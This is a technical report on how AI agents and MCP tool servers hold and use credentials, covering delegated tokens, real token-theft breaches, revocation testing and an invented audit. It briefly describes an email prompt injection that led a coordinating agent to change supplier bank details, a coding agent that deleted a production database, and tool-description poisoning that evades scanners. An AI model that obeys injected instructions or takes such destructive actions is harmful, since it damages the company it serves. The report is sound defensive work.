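Developers can also train the model to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, reduced cases of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points this way, but they say the training doesn't replace permission checks.

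When agents pass text to each other, narrow permissions for each agent may not be enough. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents, in which the agent that read email could do nothing else. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email still reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those 23 the coordinating agent changed the supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with ordinary code that extracted a few invoice fields, and the instruction didn't reach the coordinating agent in any of 40 runs.

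### Jobs with no user present

The nightly summary has no user whose permissions could limit it. The company has three main options:

- A dedicated service credential in the form of a fixed key.
- A stored user token. The head of sales logs in once, and the job uses the refresh token every night.
- A short-lived workload identity, which the job gets afresh from the platform that runs it.

Kasselman and colleagues describe how a workload identity works. When a job starts, a provisioning service checks facts about it, such as where it is running and what software it consists of. If these match the company's policy, the service issues a credential with an expiry time and automatically replaces it before then. The job can use this credential to get a token for the tool server, so no developer has to copy a long-lived key into a settings file.

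| Option | What the job can reach | If somebody copies the credential | If the head of sales leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | What the company grants the job | It works until the company replaces it | Nothing changes |
| Stored user token | What the head of sales may access, within the scope | It yields new access tokens until someone revokes it | The job stops, or continues under a former employee's name |
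| Workload identity | What the company grants the job | It soon expires | Nothing changes |

The stored token is the worst choice here because it ties a company job to one person's permissions and puts that person's name in the log. Of the other two, a workload identity protects better against theft but doesn't narrow the job's access. Okta mentions an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found a long-lived credential with far too much access and deleted a production database in seconds. The agent could have done the same damage with a short-lived credential that had the same permissions, as long as it was still valid.

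A workload identity is harder to set up if the job runs on the vendor's platform. South notes that workload identity systems rely on control of the infrastructure, and the company can't inspect the vendor's machines. It would have to either run the nightly job itself or use what OpenAI calls workload identity federation, which means accepting the vendor's statement about which program is running.

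Since the job has to read everything, the company should limit what it can do with the data. Alhindi cites Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should have at most two of these properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data, and it can change things or send data out. Customer records are private and their notes may contain text from outsiders, so the nightly agent shouldn't have any tool that writes or sends. Ordinary code can save the summary to one fixed folder.

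A stored user token does suit some scheduled jobs. If representative A wants a digest of their own customers every morning, the job should stay within A's 100 records and stop when A leaves the company. Longer tasks may need a person's decision partway through. South describes an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's accounts and finds a signing bonus above the normal limit. The agent can request approval through CIBA and continue its other work while it waits.

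Sometimes a user's permissions are too narrow for a reasonable question. A might ask how their renewal rate compares with the company average, but the assistant can't calculate that average from 100 records. Giving the assistant a service credential for such questions would bring back the original problem. Instead, the nightly job can calculate the average and publish only that number for the assistant to read.

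### Agents in shared channels

In another example from South, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent uses the officer's delegated token, which covers salary data, and everyone in the channel can see its answers. The token limits what the agent can read, but not who sees the answers.

To be safe, the agent should use only what every reader may see. If $u_1$ to $u_n$ are all the people who can read the channel, its reach should be

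$$P(u_1) \cap \dots \cap P(u_n) \cap P(a)$$

This resembles the rule that vidarh proposed, but it depends on who can read the agent's output instead of who wrote the text the agent reads. In a channel with representative A and A's manager, the assistant could discuss A's 100 customers. If representative B joined, it could no longer discuss any customers, though it could still use price lists and other shared material. But B could scroll up and read the earlier answers about A's customers.

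South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. A delegated token normally names one subject, so it doesn't show the tool server who else will read the answer. The chat platform has the list of members but usually not their permissions in the sales database. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether a model can itself control access among several users. Even a model that did well would receive the restricted record before it could withhold the record from anyone.

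Two designs are simpler. The assistant can answer in a private message, using the token of whoever asked. Or the company can give the channel's agent a dedicated service credential, limited to material every member may see, and review its access when the membership changes.

### Who favours which design

Most of the organisations that recommend delegation sell something related to it. Okta and Zitadel sell identity software, and WorkOS, which sells login software, supported South's paper. Kasselman and colleagues work for identity, security, cloud and AI companies. AWS sells a token exchange service, and OpenAI sells agents. Their agreement alone is weak evidence, but the basic argument comes from Hardy's compiler example and doesn't depend on their products.

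They disagree less than their marketing suggests. Like AWS, Kasselman and colleagues allow for agents that act on their own. Zitadel accepts a service account as an agent's identity if no other agent shares it. Okta considers a service application the wrong identity for any AI agent, although it accepts one for stable traffic between ordinary programs. For the nightly summary, they mostly disagree about how to register the job, since either kind of identity needs access to the same records.

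*Beyond OAuth* calls OAuth's kind of authorisation "fundamentally inadequate" for agents and proposes replacing it with permission for specific operations. The experiments support this criticism, because the attacks that still succeed under coarse limits use tools that the task needs. But the experiments don't yet show that a replacement would work well enough in a real company, whose outside services would also have to adopt it.

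### A rule for each type of task

The choice depends first on whether the correct result changes with who is asking. A question about customer 9002 should succeed for representative B and fail for representative A, so the agent needs the user's authority to answer it. The nightly summary should be the same whoever starts it, so the agent can produce it without the user's authority.

| Type of task | Credential | Further limits |
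|---|---|---|
| A user asks and waits for the answer | Delegated user token that also identifies the agent | The agent's own ceiling, and fresh approval for actions that are hard to undo |
| A scheduled job for one user | Stored delegated token for that job only | An end date, and approval through the user's own device for anything unplanned |
| A scheduled job for the whole company | Dedicated service credential, through a workload identity where possible | No tools for writing or sending, and a restricted list of people who can start the job or read its output |
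| A question in a shared channel | The asker's delegated token, with a private reply | For public replies, a dedicated credential limited to what all members may see |
| A service whose scopes are too coarse | The agent's own account, if all its users may see everything it reaches | Otherwise, a connector that checks each call against what the user approved |

Some older services can't identify individual users at all, so the company has to use a service credential $s$ even for users' requests. It can still prevent users from gaining access through the agent if it restricts the agent to people for whom

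$$P(s) \subseteq P(u)$$

Everyone who uses the agent must already be entitled to everything its credential can reach. The sales assistant's shared key reaches all 5,000 records, and none of the 50 representatives is entitled to all of them, so none should use the assistant with that key. If the company replaced it with a key that reached only the price list, all 50 could use the assistant.

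## Credentials held outside the organisation's control

The sales company could give each of its 50 representatives a delegated token and check every audience, and the tokens would still sit on the vendor's platform. Custody is a separate matter from authority. It consists of four powers over a credential:

- Read: see or copy the secret.
- Use: make requests with it.
- Replace: create a new one and install it wherever the old one was.
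- Revoke: make it stop working, whoever has a copy.

Anyone who can read a bearer token can use it, but a program can also use a key without reading it, for instance through a proxy that adds the key to each request. Revoking a key is easier than replacing it. If the company revokes the assistant's key, the assistant stops working until the vendor installs a new one, so people tend to put off revoking it.

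Different parties often hold different powers:

| Credential | Can read and use it | Can replace it | Can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key for the company's tool server | Company and vendor | Company creates it, vendor installs it | Company |
| A representative's refresh token for the tool server | Vendor | Vendor, after the representative logs in again | Company or vendor |
| The vendor's key for the model provider | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or model provider |
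| A representative's private key for an outside AI service | Representative, and any tool they gave it to | Representative | Representative or the AI service |

A credential is outside the company's control when the company depends on it but doesn't know it exists, or can't revoke it without somebody else's help. A vendor can store a credential without the company losing control of it. By this standard, the first two rows are acceptable if the company keeps a record of them, and the last row isn't.

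### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records, and Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

According to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used them to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said the company knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Another said that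 a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Salesforce itself had no flaw that the attackers needed, because every request carried a valid token. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed timeline:

| Date in August 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
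| 13th to 16th | The attacker explores the account, runs a first large query and counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | The attacker copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce connections for all customers |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25th | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |

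Cloudflare could have disabled the Drift account at any time, but it had no reason to until the 23rd. Being able to revoke a credential therefore helps little if a company doesn't monitor how it is used. Signs of the attack were in Cloudflare's logs, where the company later identified the addresses and programs that sent the requests. Cloudflare now recommends restricting vendors' connections to known addresses and monitoring for large exports. A sender-constrained token might also have helped, if the attackers couldn't steal its private key from the same place as the token.

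The stolen data contained further credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support messages. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers' main purpose was to collect credentials, since the attackers searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys.

Salesloft initially indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, however, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers could do this quickly only if they had a list of what they had connected.

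### The flaw at Smithery

Smithery hosts tool servers that other developers write. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, discovered that one malicious submission could give an attacker control of nearly everything Smithery hosted:

1. Smithery built each server from its developer's code. A settings file told the build system which folder to copy.
2. The researchers named the folder above their own, `..`, which turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the build.
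3. That directory contained a token for fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran the servers.
4. The build system needed the token only to store finished server images. But the token also let the researchers list 3,243 applications and run commands on the machines behind them.
5. On one hosted server, they recorded incoming requests and found a customer's key for a search service.

Most of the 3,243 applications were tool servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own system. GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have collected the secrets of thousands of customers, but it found no evidence that anyone had. The researchers reported the flaw on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October.

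GitGuardian advises that clients keep the secrets and send them to tool servers only when needed. This avoids storing keys on the server, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack, because a client had just sent the key in step 5. The attacker would have had to wait for each customer to make a request, and would have missed customers who made none before the repair.

### Klue, ten months later

A similar theft in June 2026 affected Klue, an AI platform for researching competitors. Klue has 500 companies as customers, according to Martin at the news site Salesforce Ben. Klue told The Hacker News (2026) and others that attackers had got in through a "compromised legacy credential" for an integration service. The security company Huntress, whose own sales data the attackers copied, said this was an old, unused testing credential that nobody had switched off, according to Hackread's *Salesforce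 Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data*.

The attackers then installed code that collected customers' OAuth tokens, and used them to read data at Salesforce and elsewhere. Huntress dates the break-in to 11 June, and Klue noticed unauthorised activity on the 12th. Salesforce cut off the app's connection on the 17th. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Klue revoked the affected tokens, removed the code and disabled the integrations that might be affected. Because the forgotten credential belonged to Klue, its customers could have lost data even if they had managed their own credentials perfectly.

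### Fifty small tokens in one place

The limit of 100 records per session doesn't hold for someone who steals all the delegated tokens from the vendor's store. With one token for each of the 50 representatives, the thief can reach

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{50} \left(P(u_i) \cap \text{scope}\right)$$

Since each representative has 100 different customers, this comes to 50 × 100 = 5,000 records, the same as with the single shared key.

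If the vendor keeps only hour-long access tokens, a thief gets only the tokens of representatives who used the assistant recently. If it also keeps refresh tokens, the thief gets tokens for all 50 representatives, at any hour. The daytime assistant doesn't need refresh tokens, because the representative is there to log in again. The company can configure its authorization server not to issue them to the assistant, though representatives will then have to log in more often. A digest that runs before a representative wakes up does need a refresh token.

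Encrypting the token store protects against someone who copies the disk or a backup, but much less against an intruder on the running platform, because the platform has to decrypt the tokens to use them.

The vendor has other customers too, and if 200 companies of the same size used the platform, the credentials it stores would give access to a million records. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI services. The attackers collected cloud credentials, AI keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman attributes the attack's success to the concentration of long-lived credentials in one place, which at least explains why the damage was so large.

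### Employees' own keys and accounts

An employee can give an outside tool access to company data without the security team knowing. In spring 2026, this led to a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. An employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI office product with a Vercel work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to a Context statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Vercel itself wasn't a Context customer. Attackers who broke into Context apparently took the employee's OAuth token and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

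According to Trend Micro, the companies have confirmed that the attackers then moved on to Vercel's internal systems and began going through customers' environment variables, where developers often keep keys. Vercel later suggested that the compromise of Context's app might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, as TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports.

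Because the employee used a work account, the permission appeared in a system that Vercel administered. A company can find and revoke permissions in such a system, and it can require approval before employees connect new apps. It can do none of this if a representative opens a private account with an AI service, pays for a personal key and pastes customer records into the service. The company can't see the key, and the representative keeps it after leaving. The realistic remedy is to offer an approved account good enough for people to use.

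Developers also leak credentials through their own GitHub accounts, where they often build prototypes with real company credentials. A company that scans only its own repositories doesn't find these leaks. Contractors add to the problem because they hold credentials for several clients at once. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers associated with 13 consulting firms.

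### Secrets copied into configuration files

An agent on a developer's laptop usually finds its tool servers through a configuration file, and the quickest way to make a server work is to put the password there too:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "customers": {
      "command": "customer-server",
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI": "postgresql://tool:PASSWORD@db.example.com/customers"
      }
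    }
  }
}
```

If the developer commits this file to a shared repository, everyone with access to the repository can read and use the database password. The company can still replace or revoke the password, but it no longer knows who has it.

According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), one reason these keys exist is that many services behind tool servers don't support OAuth, so users have to supply a long-term key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports figures from an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian also found popular setup guides that tell users to put a key in the configuration file or on the command line, which makes the problem worse.

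For its 2026 count, GitGuardian scanned public GitHub commits from all of 2025. It recognised secrets by their format where the service uses a fixed one, and otherwise with a trained classifier that also tries to remove false alarms. It found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. Where it could, it tested them against the services they belonged to, and 2,117 (8.8% of the total) worked at the time. About 14% of the working secrets were PostgreSQL logins, so a stranger could have opened roughly 300 databases or accounts.

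The 8.8% probably underestimates the share of secrets that were dangerous. GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret, and a password for a database behind a firewall may seem invalid from outside but still work for anyone who gets in. The 24,008 can't be converted to a rate because GitGuardian doesn't say how many configuration files it examined. Lakera does report how many packages it checked for a different file, where the coding agent Claude Code keeps local settings, including commands the user has allowed. Of about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, 428 included this file, and 33 of those files contained credentials, which is about one file in 13 and one package in 1,400.

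Once a working secret has leaked, its owner usually leaves it working. GitGuardian retested older finds in January 2026. The figures cover all kinds of secrets on public GitHub, and only those that had worked when GitGuardian first found them:

| Year found | Share still working in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

So about a quarter of owners act within the first year, and few of the others do later. GitGuardian says this is because credentials are often copied into build systems, container images and other teams' settings, and people are afraid that replacing them will break something. GitGuardian profits from alarming figures, but the result of testing whether a key still works is hard to exaggerate.

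Deleting the file doesn't help, since the password remains in the repository's history and in every copy. GitGuardian analysed data from malware that had collected secrets from 6,943 machines, most of them build servers, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and code added to agents. Skill developers removed most of the hardcoded secrets after a warning, but other people's copies of the skills still contained them.

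Chen and Zhang also found a leak specific to agents. Of the 1,708 security issues they identified in 520 skills, 73.5% came from debug messages. When an ordinary program prints its key during testing, the developer sees it. An agent framework feeds the printed text into the model's context, so the key also goes to the model provider.

GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Searching only code would miss the 28% of incidents that occurred only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys to solve urgent problems.

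### Credentials whose owners have left

When an employee leaves, the company normally disables their account. Whether their agents keep working depends on the credentials the agents use. A token from the company's identity provider usually stops working soon afterwards. An API key the employee created in another service keeps working, and so does a service account they set up. An agent that runs on its maker's credentials may stop or continue, depending on whether the connected service detects that the maker has left.

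Microsoft calls agents without an active owner "orphaned" and provides a ready-made search for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. Administrators can then quarantine an agent while they check whether anyone still needs it. Palo Alto Networks instead looks for dormant agents, which have had no chat for over 30 days, and gives the example of a developer who leaves behind an unused agent with a working service account.

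The two searches find different agents. If the sales manager who built the assistant left, the assistant would be orphaned but still in use, so a search for dormant agents would miss it. The nightly summary has an owner and runs every night, but the same search might report it as dormant because nobody chats with it. Neither search covers credentials that belong to no agent, such as Klue's old testing credential.

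### Which powers each remedy moves

A vault is a protected store from which programs fetch secrets when they run. The company can then replace a secret in one place instead of eight, and it has a record of which program fetched the secret. But if the vendor's platform fetches the key from the vault, the vendor can read the key and keep a copy.

A broker adds the credential only after the model has chosen its action:

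1. The model selects `get_customer` and a customer number.
2. The vendor's platform sends this call to the broker without the tool server's credential, along with proof of which representative is asking.
3. The broker checks the call against the company's rules.
4. The broker adds the credential and passes the call to the tool server.
5. The record comes back through the broker, and the credential stays there.

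The vendor can use the credential through the broker but never reads it. The proof in step 2 has to be more than a name, as the ServiceNow flaw showed. The platform also needs its own credential to connect to the broker, so the vendor still holds at least one secret.

Hartman proposes a variant in which the agent receives a token for one task, valid for perhaps 60 seconds. One part of the broker decides whether to allow a request and holds no credentials. Another part issues tokens, but only with a signed approval from the first. Hartman correctly argues that an intruder on the second part still can't approve requests, but an intruder who can copy the long-lived credentials kept there doesn't need an approval. The design protects well against a misled agent but less well against a break-in at the broker.

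Short-lived tokens make old copies useless but do little to stop a fast thief, as the three-minute theft from Cloudflare shows. A 60-second token that gives access to all 5,000 records may last long enough for a thief to copy every record. Short-lived tokens work best when each one also gives access to very little.

Workload identity federation, an option for jobs like the nightly summary, removes the need for the vendor to store a secret for the company. The vendor's platform signs a statement identifying the running program, and the company's authorization server exchanges that statement for a short-lived token. This leaves no secret in a settings file for an attacker to copy, but an attacker who controls the vendor's signing system could obtain tokens from every customer that trusts it.

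| Remedy | Can the vendor read a long-lived secret? | What can the vendor use? | Who replaces the credential? | How does the company cut the vendor off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company vault | Yes, if its platform fetches one | The secret, until the company revokes it | Company | Revokes the secret at the service |
| Broker run by the company | Only its own key for the broker | Any call that the broker allows | Company | Blocks the vendor at the broker |
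| Short-lived tokens | No, unless it keeps refresh tokens | Each token until it expires | Company's authorization server | Stops issuing tokens |
| Workload identity federation | No | Any token that the company's rules allow | Both sides, automatically | Stops trusting the vendor's statements |

In the last two rows, and with Hartman's broker, cutting off the vendor only prevents new tokens from being issued. OpenAI warns that responders still have to deal with tokens a broker has already issued. It also treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because a stopped agent may leave a valid token behind, and an agent without a token may still be working on data it has fetched.

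### Would a specialist guard the credentials better?

Judging by the 64% figure, most companies are not very good at looking after secrets. A supplier with a security team might do better, and there is some evidence that suppliers act quickly once they know of a problem. Smithery replaced its exposed token within a day, and Salesloft revoked the Drift connections three days before Cloudflare heard about the theft.

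Let $p$ be the chance that attackers steal a company's credentials from its own store in a given year, and $q$ the chance that they steal them from the supplier's. The supplier is safer for a single company if $q < p$. However, a store that serves $n$ customers is worth more to an attacker, so $q$ probably rises with $n$. A theft from a shared store also affects all its customers at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 companies each have $p = 1\%$. Together they would suffer seven thefts a year on average. A shared supplier with $q = 0.5\%$ would lower that average to 3.5, but all 700 companies would lose their credentials together, about once every 200 years. An individual customer should prefer the supplier in this example, but anyone who would have to help all 700 victims in the same week might not.

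There are no good public estimates of $p$ or $q$, but the objection depends on the supplier specialising in guarding credentials, and Salesloft and Klue didn't. They sold a chat agent and a research tool, and stored tokens because their products needed them. The objection is fairly convincing for an identity provider or a company that sells vaults, but much weaker for a typical agent vendor. It also applies mainly to reading and replacing credentials. The company loses nothing by keeping its own list of credentials, its own logs and its own way to revoke access, however good the supplier is.

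### The revocation check

The first half of the check is an inventory.

1. In the identity provider, list every application that employees or administrators have approved, with its permissions, and every service account. A grant like the one to Context.ai would appear here.
2. In each connected service, list the API keys, personal access tokens and connected applications. The identity provider doesn't show a key that somebody created inside the database or the sales software.
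3. Run a secret scanner over code, repository histories, chat and ticket systems, and the configuration files of agents on laptops. Revoke whatever it finds, even if the file has since been deleted.
4. Ask each agent vendor which credentials it stores for the company. Compare the answer with the lists from steps 1 and 2.
5. For every credential, write down an owner who still works at the company, the agent that uses it, what it can reach, when somebody last used it, and who can read, use, replace and revoke it.

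The second half measures whether revocation works. The tester needs permission from the company and the vendor, a test representative and an invented customer.

1. Connect the assistant to the test representative's account in the usual way.
2. Have the assistant look up the invented customer every 30 seconds, and confirm that the requests appear in the tool server's log.
3. Ask a colleague who didn't set up the connection to revoke it, using only the company's own systems. Note the time.
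4. Let the requests continue for at least twice the lifetime of an access token, and note the last one that succeeds.
5. Restore the connection and repeat the test by disabling the representative's account, as the company would if that person left.
6. Repeat it with a test copy of any fixed key, and once while the assistant is in the middle of a long task.

The delay is the time from the revocation to the last successful request. If the tool server checks only a token's signature and expiry, and tokens last an hour, the delay can be almost an hour. The company can reduce it by using shorter-lived tokens, or by having the tool server check each token with the authorization server, which adds a request to every call. As in the two-user test, the tester should judge the result from the log, not the chat.

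| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests stop within the limit that the company has set | Pass |
| Requests stop when the access token expires, but after the limit | Fail, tokens last too long or the server doesn't check for revocation |
| Requests still succeed after the access token should have expired | Fail, the vendor can renew the token or has another credential |
| Nobody at the company can revoke the credential without the vendor | Fail |
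| The server refuses, but the assistant still gives details of the customer | Finding, the vendor keeps copies of the data |
| A credential has no owner | Finding, until somebody adopts or revokes it |

For a credential with no owner and no sign of a leak, the company can disable it for a few weeks before deleting it, if the service allows this. If a forgotten job breaks, someone will complain, and the company can switch the credential back on and record that person as its owner. A leaked credential shouldn't get this grace period.

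## Auditing one agent from end to end

An audit runs all the earlier checks on one agent. It can also find faults that no single check shows, because a weakness at one hop can make a weakness at another much worse.

Suppose the sales company has moved on from the quick version of its assistant. Representatives now log in individually, the tool server exchanges their tokens before it calls the contracts service, and the nightly job has its own key. The company thinks it has finished and asks a tester to confirm this. (The results below are invented, like the company.)

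### Inventory and map

The tester starts with the company's list of agents, tool servers and credentials, then compares it with the identity provider's records, the vendor's answers and a scan of the company's networks. The NSA recommends an inventory that also records each tool's version, patch history and known security problems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not in the register.

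The comparison turns up three things that weren't on the company's list. The network team has put a load balancer in front of the tool server. The nightly job saves its summaries in a folder that the daytime assistant can search. And a developer once started a second copy of the tool server for a demonstration and forgot about it. The map now looks like this:

```text
Day:      browser -> vendor's platform -> load balancer -> tool server -> database

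tool server -> contracts service
                     vendor's platform -> model provider
                     vendor's platform -> summary folder (reads)

Night:               vendor's platform -> load balancer -> tool server -> database
                     vendor's platform -> model provider
                     vendor's platform -> summary folder (writes)

Unlisted: office network -> old tool server -> database
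```

Day and night need separate lines because the assistant uses a different authority for each job.

### The order of the checks

1. Get permission from everyone who owns a hop, including the vendor and the contracts team. Create test representatives A and B and the invented customers 9001 and 9002, which serve for all the later steps.
2. Read the configuration, code and logs. This changes nothing on the live system.
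3. Send requests without a credential to every server on the map. This comes early because a server that ignores tokens would accept any token in the later tests, so their results would mean little.
4. Test the encryption of each hop.
5. Run the two-user test on every tool and on the stored summaries.
6. Inspect the token at each hop, and send tokens to services that should refuse them.
7. Send altered login requests.
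8. Test revocation last, because it interrupts the service. By then the tester should also know every credential the assistant holds, and can tell which one is keeping a request alive.

The tester should report a critical finding the same day. The old tool server, for instance, shouldn't keep running while the tester finishes the report.

### The result, hop by hop

The severity depends on what an attacker could reach and on what the attacker would need beforehand.

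| Hop | Finding | Evidence | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to vendor's platform | None | The platform refuses plain HTTP and requires the company login | None | None |
| Platform to model provider | Untested | The vendor hasn't sent its TLS settings | Open | Give the vendor a deadline |
| Platform to load balancer | The balancer writes whole `Authorization` headers to its log | The test token appears in the log | Medium | Mask the header and delete old entries |
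| Load balancer to tool server | The tool `search_customers` ignores who is asking | A's search returned customer 9002 | High | Row-level security in the database |
| Tool server to database | Plain connection | Customer 9001's name is readable in a network recording | High | Require TLS |
| Tool server to contracts service | The service accepts tokens issued for the tool server | It answered A's misplaced token with a contract | Medium | Check the audience |
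| Nightly job to load balancer | A fixed key, 14 months old, whose owner has left | Key list and staff directory | Medium | Workload identity and a new owner |
| Assistant to summary folder | Representatives can learn about colleagues' customers | The assistant told A a made-up fact about customer 9002 | High | Take the folder out of the assistant's search |
| Office network to old tool server | The server asks for no credential | It returned customer 9001 to an ordinary laptop | Critical | Save its logs, switch it off and replace its database password |

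The original tool, `get_customer`, passed the two-user test. A developer added `search_customers` later and left out the limit, which is why the tester has to repeat the test for every tool.

The unencrypted database connection deserves more than a medium rating, even though an intruder would first have to get onto the server network. The nightly job reads every record over that connection, so a recording of one night's traffic would contain all 5,000.

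The altered login requests revealed no problems. The revocation test also passed, because the last successful request came 52 minutes after the company disabled A's account, within the company's one-hour limit.

### Two medium findings that add up to a serious one

About 30 people in the IT department and at a contractor can search the load balancer's log. The representatives' tokens in the log expire within an hour, so old entries are almost useless, and the finding by itself is medium severity. The nightly key is also medium severity, because it is the right kind of credential for the job, the vendor keeps it in a protected store, and it crosses the internet only over TLS.

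But the nightly job also goes through the load balancer, which writes the key to the log. Any of those 30 people, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, can copy a key that opens all 5,000 records and never expires. The tester reports this as a separate finding and rates it high.

The company should mask the header first, then replace the key, and then delete the old log entries, including copies in backups. If it replaces the key before masking the header, the job will write the new key to the log the following night. The company should also look for requests that used the old key outside the job's usual hours.

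To find such combinations, the tester can write down what an attacker needs to exploit each finding and what the attacker gains from it. Two findings can be combined if exploiting one gives the attacker something needed to exploit the other. The seven findings in the table make only 21 pairs, so the tester can check them by hand.

Combinations of flaws are probably common. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 39 of the 119 servers (32.8%) had flaws in at least three of the four categories. Microsoft describes an agent that a support worker connects to an internal database through MCP and then shares without a login, because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten misconfigurations on its list in this one agent.

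### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and code review | What should happen at each hop, including hops the tester can't reach | Servers that nobody listed, and settings that the running system doesn't use |
| Probing | Whether a server really accepts a request it should refuse | Faults that don't affect the reply, and tools or networks the tester didn't try |
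| Token inspection | Whose authority a request carries, and where it should work | Whether the receiving service enforces any of this |
| Logs | What happened to real requests, including past ones | Requests that nobody logged, and misuse that looks normal |
| Revocation test | How long access lasts after the company cuts it off | Credentials the tester doesn't know about, and copies of the data |

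Only a request for something A shouldn't see revealed the fault in `search_customers`. Token inspection would have shown a valid token for A, and the log would have shown A's name and a successful search. No probe would have found the header in the load balancer's log, because the balancer handled every request correctly. A configuration review couldn't have found the old tool server, which wasn't in any current configuration.

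Code review and probing can also give very different results across many servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and flagged 9.57% for unauthenticated exposure. Zhou and colleagues probed live servers and found no authentication on 40.55%. Much of the difference comes from which servers were studied, since only about a third of the registry's version records declare a remote address. The method probably contributes too, because Kraishan's scanner looks for lines such as one that disables authentication, and a developer who never thought about authentication may not have written any such line.

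### How far to trust an automated check

The detector that Zhou and colleagues built raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked them by hand and found 325 true and 54 false, a precision of 85.75%. They also found one flaw that the detector had missed. But the false alarms were all in four of the nine flaw types:

| What the detector reported | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server accepts an unregistered client ID | 12 | 18 | 40% |
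| Missing or predictable `state` | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Server accepts an unregistered redirect address | 28 | 25 | 53% |
| PKCE on the first of two logins only | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| The other five types | 270 to 280 | 0 | 100% |

The range in the last row comes from the mismatch between the study's total and its counts by type. Forty-three of the false alarms happened because the detector followed at most five redirects, and some servers refused the request only after the fifth. In the other 11, the detector confused the login under test with unrelated logins in the same traffic. An alert about an unregistered client ID was therefore more likely to be false than true, which can't be seen from the overall precision.

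Kraishan's scanner searches code for suspicious patterns. In a manual check of 294 of its findings, 56% were real. Precision was 79% for token passthrough, 71% for unauthenticated exposure, 38% for badly handled secrets and 17% for command injection. Pattern matching is better suited to finding a caller's token in an outgoing header than to determining whether a piece of text ever reaches a command shell.

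Kraishan also checked 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two, a miss rate of 1.7% that Kraishan treats as small. But the scanner left about 244,000 files unflagged. If the 120 were a random sample of those, the scanner missed problems in roughly 4,000 files. It produced only 4,719 findings in total, many of them false, so it may well have missed more real problems than it found. The estimate of 4,000 files could be more than three times too high or too low, because it rests on the problems found in two files.

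Results also depend on what a detector counts. Padilla reports tool poisoning, which includes hostile instructions in a tool's description, on 47 of 414 audited servers, while Kraishan found none in 14,353. Padilla's category also covers tool definitions that change during a session. Padilla hasn't measured the precision of the individual tests.

Scanners that judge a server by its tool descriptions are poor at detecting hostile servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, in its offline mode, on 1,907 sessions from a collection built around tampered servers. The scanner detected 15.9% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 16.3% of the harmless sessions, so an alert carried practically no information. It missed reworded instructions and any change to a server's code that left the description unchanged. *VIPER-MCP* (2026)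 found that a Cisco tool using a language model as judge, which saw only the descriptions, labelled powerful but legitimate tools as unsafe.

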